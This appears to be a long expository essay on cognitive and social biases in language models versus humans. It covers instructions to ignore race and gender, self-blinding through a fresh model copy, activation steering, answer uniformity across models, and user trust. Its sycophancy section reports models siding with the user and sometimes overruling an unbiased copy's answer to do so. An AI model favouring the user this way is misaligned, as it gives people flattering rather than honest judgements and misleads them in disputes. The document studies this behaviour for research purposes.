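Ignoring a fact is harder than never learning it. In a 2022 experiment by Jürgen Huber and colleagues, reviewers read the same finance paper with either a Nobel laureate, his little-known co-author or no one named as the author. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 65% who saw the co-author's and 48% who saw no name. Reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper have no bias about the author to estimate and correct.

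However, blinding also prevents people from making allowances. Luc Behaghel and colleagues (2015) removed the names from a random selection of job applications to French companies that had volunteered for the trial. The companies then became less likely to interview minority candidates. One explanation is that recruiters who could see a candidate's background had been more forgiving of weaknesses in their CV.

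### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

Instructions do little to correct models' biases either. For example, telling models to think like rational investors hardly changed their answers. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested whether a model can ignore a person's race and gender when asked to. Christian and Mazor could check this exactly by removing that information and asking the model again.

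The test used 65 yes/no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" was always the better outcome for that person. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, making 520 questions. A further version used "they" and left out race and gender, and the model's answer to it served as the reference.

The decisions came from an older dataset written by a language model, in which versions of the same question differed in more than the facts being tested. Christian and Mazor removed the words for race and found that in 91% of the sets, questions that should then have been identical still differed. For example, a 60-year-old military recruit could be described as "young" or "elderly" depending on race and gender. They therefore rewrote the questions from templates in which only race, gender and the associated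 grammar changed.

They measured the answers in logits. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes":

logit = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

A logit of 0 means "yes" and "no" are equally likely, 1 means a 73% chance of "yes", 3 means 95% and 5 means 99.3%. Negative values mean "no" is more likely. The table shows the average distance between a model's answers and its reference answers, in logits.

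| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Without an instruction, both models favoured some groups over others. The first three instructions mostly reduced these average differences, although both models still favoured Black people. But every instruction moved individual answers further from the reference. The largest error came from asking the model what it would have decided without the information, which is the most direct request for the reference answer.

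A large shift in logits does not always change a decision. Raising the probability of "yes" from 99.3% to 99.99% is a shift of more than four logits, but the answer is "yes" either way. Christian and Mazor report, however, that the question about not knowing made "yes" much more likely, particularly where the reference answer was "no", so the shifts had practical consequences.

### Fairer on average but further from the reference

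An instruction can reduce the difference between groups and still make individual answers worse if it shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. Here is an invented example for one loan application, in logits.

| Version of the question | Man | Woman | Gap between them | Average distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender removed (reference) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender stated | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
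| Gender stated, with an instruction to ignore it | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The instruction eliminated the gap between the man and the woman, but it also raised the chance of approval from 27% in the reference to 95%. A bank that only wanted to stop discriminating would not want its approval standard to become so much more lenient.

Group averages can also hide opposite biases in different decisions. On one question about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 normally favoured men by 0.67 logits. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits. In an average, this bias may cancel out a bias towards men in another decision, but male applicants for this scholarship would still be at a disadvantage.

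Some of the shift may come from the wording of the instructions rather than from a failure to ignore the information. A sentence about discrimination could make a model's answers more generous even when the information about the person is redacted. Adding the same sentence to the redacted questions would measure this effect. Both models are also fairly old and had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. Newer models that can reason first may do better.

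### Asking an uninformed copy

In the last condition of the table above, the conversation contained both the original and the redacted version. Telling the model to disregard the original eliminated any significant difference between groups, but the individual answers were still far from the reference.

Christian and Mazor therefore gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves, a method they call self-blinding. The copy has the same weights but receives only the text the model sends. If a user asks whether a magazine should publish a photographer's picture, the model can remove the photographer's race and gender, send the rest to the copy and read its answer before replying.

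The models did not use the tool reliably. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing these, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. They almost never used the tool when told not to discriminate.

The redacted questions also leaked information. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its questions after the instruction to ignore these facts, and in 18% after the question about not knowing. It therefore sent a question without gendered pronouns in at most 16% of cases after the first prompt (0.24 × 0.67) and 29% after the second (0.35 × 0.82). Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% and 65% of its questions, respectively, and sometimes stated the race or gender outright. Some of the models' messages described the situation but omitted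 the question.

To test what self-blinding could achieve without these mistakes, the researchers supplied correctly redacted questions and the copy's answers. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer. Their answers were then closer to the reference than with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

This strong result shows that a model will usually follow an uninformed copy of itself, but it does not show that the model can decide when to consult the copy or what to hide from it. An organisation that already knows which facts are irrelevant could remove them before the model sees the case, so self-blinding is more useful when the information is already in the conversation. Even then, the copy may respond to clues that nobody thought to remove, such as dialect, and it still has any bias that does not depend on the missing facts.

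People have no equivalent. Someone else can hide a name from them, and they can ask a colleague who has not seen it, but the colleague has different knowledge and biases. Their memory of what they thought earlier is also unreliable. Some of Fischhoff's participants had answered the Aladdin question before they learned the answer. People had originally given "Chinese" a probability of 13% on average, but these participants remembered giving it 25%. A written record of the first judgement avoids this problem, but only if people make one before they learn the answer.

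### When the user is a party to a dispute

Christian and Mazor used the same method on sycophancy, which may partly come from training on users' preferences. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up, and told each from both sides. The model always saw both accounts and had to choose a side. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled as the user's, so a fair model would support the same position whoever held it.

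Qwen's support for a position was 16.10 logits higher when the user held it than when another person did, and GPT-4.1's was 9.34 higher. No instruction brought Qwen's figure below 11. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 when the user asked it to ignore who was asking or to answer as if it did not know. When the user told it not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favoured the other person by 5.94.

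Self-blinding worked less well for sycophancy than for race and gender. Qwen almost never consulted a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 did so in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, but often left out information that the copy needed. The researchers again supplied the redacted questions themselves, with random letters in place of "my side" and "their side". Sycophancy was then much lower than with instructions alone, but did not disappear.

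Sycophancy remained because the models sometimes overruled the copy, more often when the copy's answer went against the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they had the copy's unbiased answer and rejected it.

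The evidence does not establish that the model overrules the copy knowingly. After the copy has answered, the context still shows which side the user is on, so this can still influence the next token as it did before. GPT-4.1 also overruled the copy 17% of the time when the copy agreed with the user, which sycophancy cannot explain. The closest human parallel is the jurors who used the illegal phone call because they thought it was good evidence, but researchers in those experiments asked people what they wanted to do. Self-blinding has the advantage of leaving a record, so an auditor can see what the copy said and when the model departed from it.

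### Changing the model's activations

The CogBias study by Huang and colleagues tested both warnings and a more direct intervention. Warnings to think carefully and rely on objective facts greatly reduced three models' preference for whichever option came first in a list, but made biases of judgement slightly worse. For hyperbolic discounting, the share of answers that matched the model's answer to the neutral version fell from 42.8% to 21.8%. As in Christian and Mazor's experiments, an instruction meant to remove an influence moved answers away from those the model gave without that influence.

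Huang and colleagues then tried to reduce the biases inside Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They recorded each model's activations for pairs of prompts, one encouraging it to trust a mental shortcut and the other encouraging it to question the shortcut. The average difference between the two gave a direction, v, which they subtracted from the activations while the model answered new questions:

h′ = h − αv

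Here h stands for the original activations at one layer, h′ for the altered activations and α for the strength of the change. At the best settings, the study's bias score, the share of answers classed as biased, fell by 26% to 32%.

The study also reports that this lowered Llama's scores by less than one percentage point on average across 25 tests of other abilities. But those tests used an α of 0.1, which reduced its bias score by only 0.05 to 0.09. The large reductions in bias needed an α between 1.6 and 3.0, and could harm other abilities much more. In preliminary runs, accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 100% to 6.7% at an α of 0.5.

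Qwen's accuracy fell by an average of 19.0 points, and by 50.5 points on a test of medical knowledge, with the α of 2.2 used for judgement biases such as anchoring. It fell by about one point or less with the α of 0.1 used for social biases and the preference for the first option.

It is also doubtful that the intervention removed the biases themselves. Huang and colleagues repeated it with random directions and found no statistically significant difference from the original directions in any of the eight combinations of model and type of bias. In three, the random directions reduced the bias score slightly more. Disturbing a network may simply make its answers less systematic. Choosing at random would remove a model's preference for the first option, but would also make its answers useless.

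More precise changes are possible in simpler networks. Russin and colleagues, for example, erased a learned bias from small transformers. But those networks had trained on a single artificial task, so the researchers knew exactly what to look for.

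## How answers vary, and what lasts after a conversation

A bias is an average tendency, and individual answers can vary a lot around it. Two teachers who both favour neat handwriting rarely favour it equally, and either may mark the same essay differently next week. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a study of computing courses in which 28 graders using the same marking scheme hardly agreed with one another and did not reliably repeat their own earlier marks. In British clinical exams, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

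Copies of a language model have identical weights, so they do not differ from one another as two teachers do. Their answers vary because the software draws tokens at random, and because users word their questions differently and supply different contexts. A setting called temperature, T, controls the random part:

new probability ∝ old probability^(1/T)

If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, the more likely token's probability rises to 94% at T = 0.5 and approaches 100% as T approaches 0.

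### Four departures from human behaviour

Stamatogiannakis, Ghodsinia and colleagues (2025), in *How human is the machine?*, tested models on well-documented human biases in ten experiments, with 66,000 conversations in total. They found four kinds of departure from human behaviour:

- Models reduced or corrected a human bias.
- Models exaggerated it.
- Models showed the opposite bias.
- Models answered the same or similar prompts inconsistently. Answers differed when the researchers asked the same model again later, between models, and between independent studies.

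Earlier sections described weaker, stronger and reversed biases. This inconsistency also suggests that models differ from people. If people's answers to a question stay much the same from month to month and a model's do not, the model must have differed from people at least once. However, developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so its weights may have changed between the two dates. Inconsistency between studies is the weakest part of this evidence, because studies of people also disagree with each other.

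### A narrower spread

When the model and prompt stay the same, a model's answers often vary much less than people's. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared people and models as sellers in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The seller sets a reserve price from 0 to 100. If no bid reaches it, the item stays unsold, and if only one does, the winner pays the reserve price.

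For each model, the researchers set up 40 sellers and gave each one a real person's age, gender, race and field of study. Each seller played 60 rounds. The last column of the table shows how varied the prices were, expressed as the number of equally common prices that would have the same entropy H (2 to the power H).

| Seller | Average profit | Average reserve price | Standard deviation of price | Effective number of prices |
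|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.8 | 27.3 | 23.3 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.5 | 23.4 | 8.4 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.1 | 18.2 | 7.6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 16.1 | 11.7 | 3 |

Profits were similar because competition between bidders usually pushes the final price above the reserve. Repeating the whole experiment gave results that correlated above 0.99 with the original ones. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference, so random sampling added almost nothing to the variety. The models varied more when they were given part of a real person's record to continue, but still less than people did.

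The models mostly agreed on reserve prices that were too low to maximise average profit, so their low variation does not show that they had found the best price. People's prices were also too low on average, but varied much more. The best reserve price r satisfies r × f(r) = 1 − F(r), where F(r) is the probability that a bidder values the item at less than r and f is the slope of F. For the two distributions of bidders in this experiment, r is about 42 and 63, however many bidders there are. All the averages in the table are far below both figures.

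Surveys show a similar pattern. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares answers from people and models to an open question about how drone operators should handle their data. A typical model answer covered four themes and a typical human answer only one, so each model answer looked richer, but the model answers were more alike. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.535, compared with 0.347 for people. Requests to delete the data also appeared in only 11.1% of model answers, compared with 29.6% of human answers.

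In a shopping survey covered in *Beyond Averages* (2026), several models were good at predicting which combinations of brand and promotion people would find more attractive, with correlations above 0.85. They were much worse at reproducing how much people's answers varied.

### Different models, similar answers

Using several models might restore some of the missing variety, but Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, found that models' answers resembled one another more than people's did. They gave 102 people and 22 models the same creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. The models' individual answers were at least as original as people's, but they were less varied as a group, even when the researchers kept only one model from each of seven developers. Asking the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less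 varied than people's.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and found that answers from different developers' models are becoming more similar. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between these answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, where 0 means identical answers. On 100 open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues compared complete lists of uses, so some of the larger fall could come from lists becoming more alike in length or layout.

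The best-known study of this similarity, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), is less convincing. It tested 25 models on open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The time metaphors seemed to fall into two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers.

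In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor task with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. They also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity because both answered the same request. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. But neither study asked people for metaphors, and many people would probably compare time to a river too.

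Similarity matters more when someone combines several judgements, because only independent errors cancel out. If the errors of N forecasters all correlate at ρ, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict the outcomes of 568 yes/no questions from a forecasting website. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, and three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters. Ten copies of one model are equivalent to only about 1.4, according to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026).

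Spiro's comparison with people is loose because the human range comes from other research. The correlation also reflects more than shared bias. An error here is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Any two cautious forecasters will also have similar errors when an event surprises them both.

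### The same question in other words

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time may still change it when the question changes slightly. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, NTU Singapore's summary of the auction study, says models react more sharply than people to small changes in a scenario, but gives no figures. In the moral dilemmas described earlier, opposite wordings shifted four models' answers more than people's.

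In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) distinguished between repeating a question and rewording it. Their 544 easy questions form 136 groups of four. The questions in a group differ in names, clause order or picture details, but require the same skill. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these results, they calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each.

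The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes were random, it would get all sixteen answers right in about 70% of the groups (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, because it tended to fail the same questions each time. When one of the twelve best models gave any wrong answers in a group, it usually failed only one of the four questions.

Different models also tended to fail the same version of a question. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions produced 11 wrong answers in 324 tries. Rewording the question probably would have exposed the mistake, but asking the same model again or asking a second one rarely would have.

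Four people also answered the original question in each group. They were right 90.8% of the time, and all four were right on 63% of the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all four tries for 97.5% of the questions, so four tries by a model vary much less than answers from four people. Nobody asked the same person twice or gave people the reworded versions, so we don't know how much rewording would affect them. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had failed and at least three of the four people had solved, which makes models look worse in comparison.

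### Predicting a population and predicting a person

Researchers who want more human variety from a model often describe a person and ask the model to answer as that person would. Binz and colleagues tested this method, called persona prompting, on Psych-201, their collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. They put a short interview with the participant before each transcript, with lines such as "What is your age?" and the answer "35". The interview also covered gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available.

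The interview barely changed how well models predicted the participant's responses. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 (a slightly worse fit) for a small Llama model to d = 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B. It was just as weak in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

A model can match a population without predicting individuals well. Suppose 90% of younger people and 50% of older people choose option A, and the two groups are equally large. A model that gives A a probability of 70% for everybody matches the population, and its average score for individuals is 0.61 on Binz and colleagues' measure, where lower is better. A model that gives each age group its correct probability scores 0.51. Both models predict that 70% of people choose A, so a test that compares only averages cannot distinguish them.

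Models may have learned how age or education affects choices despite the near-zero effect. The models' input also included each participant's earlier choices in the experiment, and after thirty choices someone's age may add little information. Measuring the effect on first responses alone would show whether this explains the result.

Richer information seems to help. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports that simulated people varied more when researchers built them from a real person's survey answers than from demographic facts alone. In the interview study by Li and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o predicted people better from an interview on the same topic than from one on another topic. But a detailed role doesn't guarantee that a model will answer like the people it simulates. When models played security experts in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate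 Experts* (2026), repeated answers from one model agreed with each other more than with the real experts' answers.

### Where a correction goes

A colleague who learns that an irrelevant number influenced her estimate may still remember this a month later, though people often forget such lessons. If a user points out the same mistake to a model, the correction lasts only for that conversation. Asked the original question in a new conversation, the model will give each possible answer with the same probability as before, so the bias will be just as strong.

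In chatbots with a memory feature, the software keeps notes about the user or searches earlier conversations, and adds some of what it finds to the context. A correction carries over to the next conversation only if the software has saved it and retrieves it at the right moment, and the model then has to apply it properly. As the previous section described, models told to ignore a fact often overcorrect, and they may do the same when the instruction comes from a stored note.

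Only later training puts a correction into the weights. For example, a developer could train a model on pairs of questions, one with an irrelevant number and one without, and reward it for giving the same answer to both.

| Where the correction is | What changes | Which later answers it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| A person's memory | The person | All of that person's, until they forget |
| Context | The text in front of the model | Those in the same conversation |
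| Stored memory | Notes outside the model | Those to the same user, if the software retrieves the note |
| Later training | The weights | Those to every user of the new version |

Correcting a person therefore has a wider effect than correcting a model in a chat, but a much narrower one than retraining the model. Stored memory can also make answers vary more between users, since two people who ask the same question no longer give the model the same context. This variation depends on what each user has said, so it does not necessarily resemble the differences between human advisers. Earlier experiments found that giving a model a profile of the user can make it more likely to agree with that user.

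### Expecting human expertise

Users partly rely on generalising from answers they have already seen when deciding which tasks to trust a model with. This works fairly well with people, whose abilities tend to go together. For example, someone who can solve physics equations can usually add.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its likely performance on another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. They changed it more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing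 a right one.

These expectations were often wrong. For example, after seeing a model correctly track the positions of players in a football match, participants became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly. Llama 2 70B got the first question right but the second wrong.

In a smaller experiment on chemistry and logic, participants saw answers from both people and models without knowing which was which. Their expectations matched people's accuracy better than they matched models' accuracy. Since participants could not have applied different rules to the two, the difference must come from how people's and models' abilities are distributed. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan explains that models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would". The evidence for this contrast is thin because the experiment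 covered only chemistry and logic, and only 15 people supplied the human answers.

Vafa and colleagues also conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are costly, because people trust them too much. They used a small language model, trained on the survey, to estimate what people would believe, and scored those beliefs with

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where b is the estimated belief that the answer will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. At α = 99, the result depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about answers that turn out wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379, the lowest of eight models, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored 0.392. That corresponds to an average confidence of roughly 62% in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% in Alpaca's, which is hardly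 a difference. The stronger conclusion is that people were far too confident about both.

Those models are now old, but the mismatch in abilities has not disappeared. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models on 19 kinds of easy question and found that models tended to do better on the kinds that people did worse on, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest skills. The size of the correlation partly reflects the choice of questions, since the researchers wrote all of them to make models fail. Still, a user who sees a current model solve a hard logic puzzle has little reason to assume it can count the mugs in a photograph.

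### One bias in many conversations

When many people use the same model, its bias can have a different effect from a human bias of the same average size. Suppose that ten lenders each wrongly reject 20% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular sound applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that gives an applicant the same verdict every time, the average rejection rate is still 20%, but the same applicants are rejected everywhere, so applying elsewhere doesn't help them.

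Real lenders' mistakes are not independent, and a model's verdicts may vary with how each lender words the question, so the actual contrast would be smaller. Shared bias is also easier to find and correct. An auditor who finds it in one lender's system has probably found it in all ten, and one round of training could correct it for everyone faster than anyone could retrain ten thousand loan officers.

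UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* reports that model-written summaries changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases, and that their more positive framing affected what readers did. This shows that a model's bias can influence a decision in an experiment, but not how often it does so in ordinary use or whether it has already made people's judgements more uniform.

Spiro looked for signs that language models influence people's forecasts outside the laboratory, using 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but they would also have done so if forecasters were learning more about the right answer. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one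 it estimated, and its forecasters were far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' predictions.
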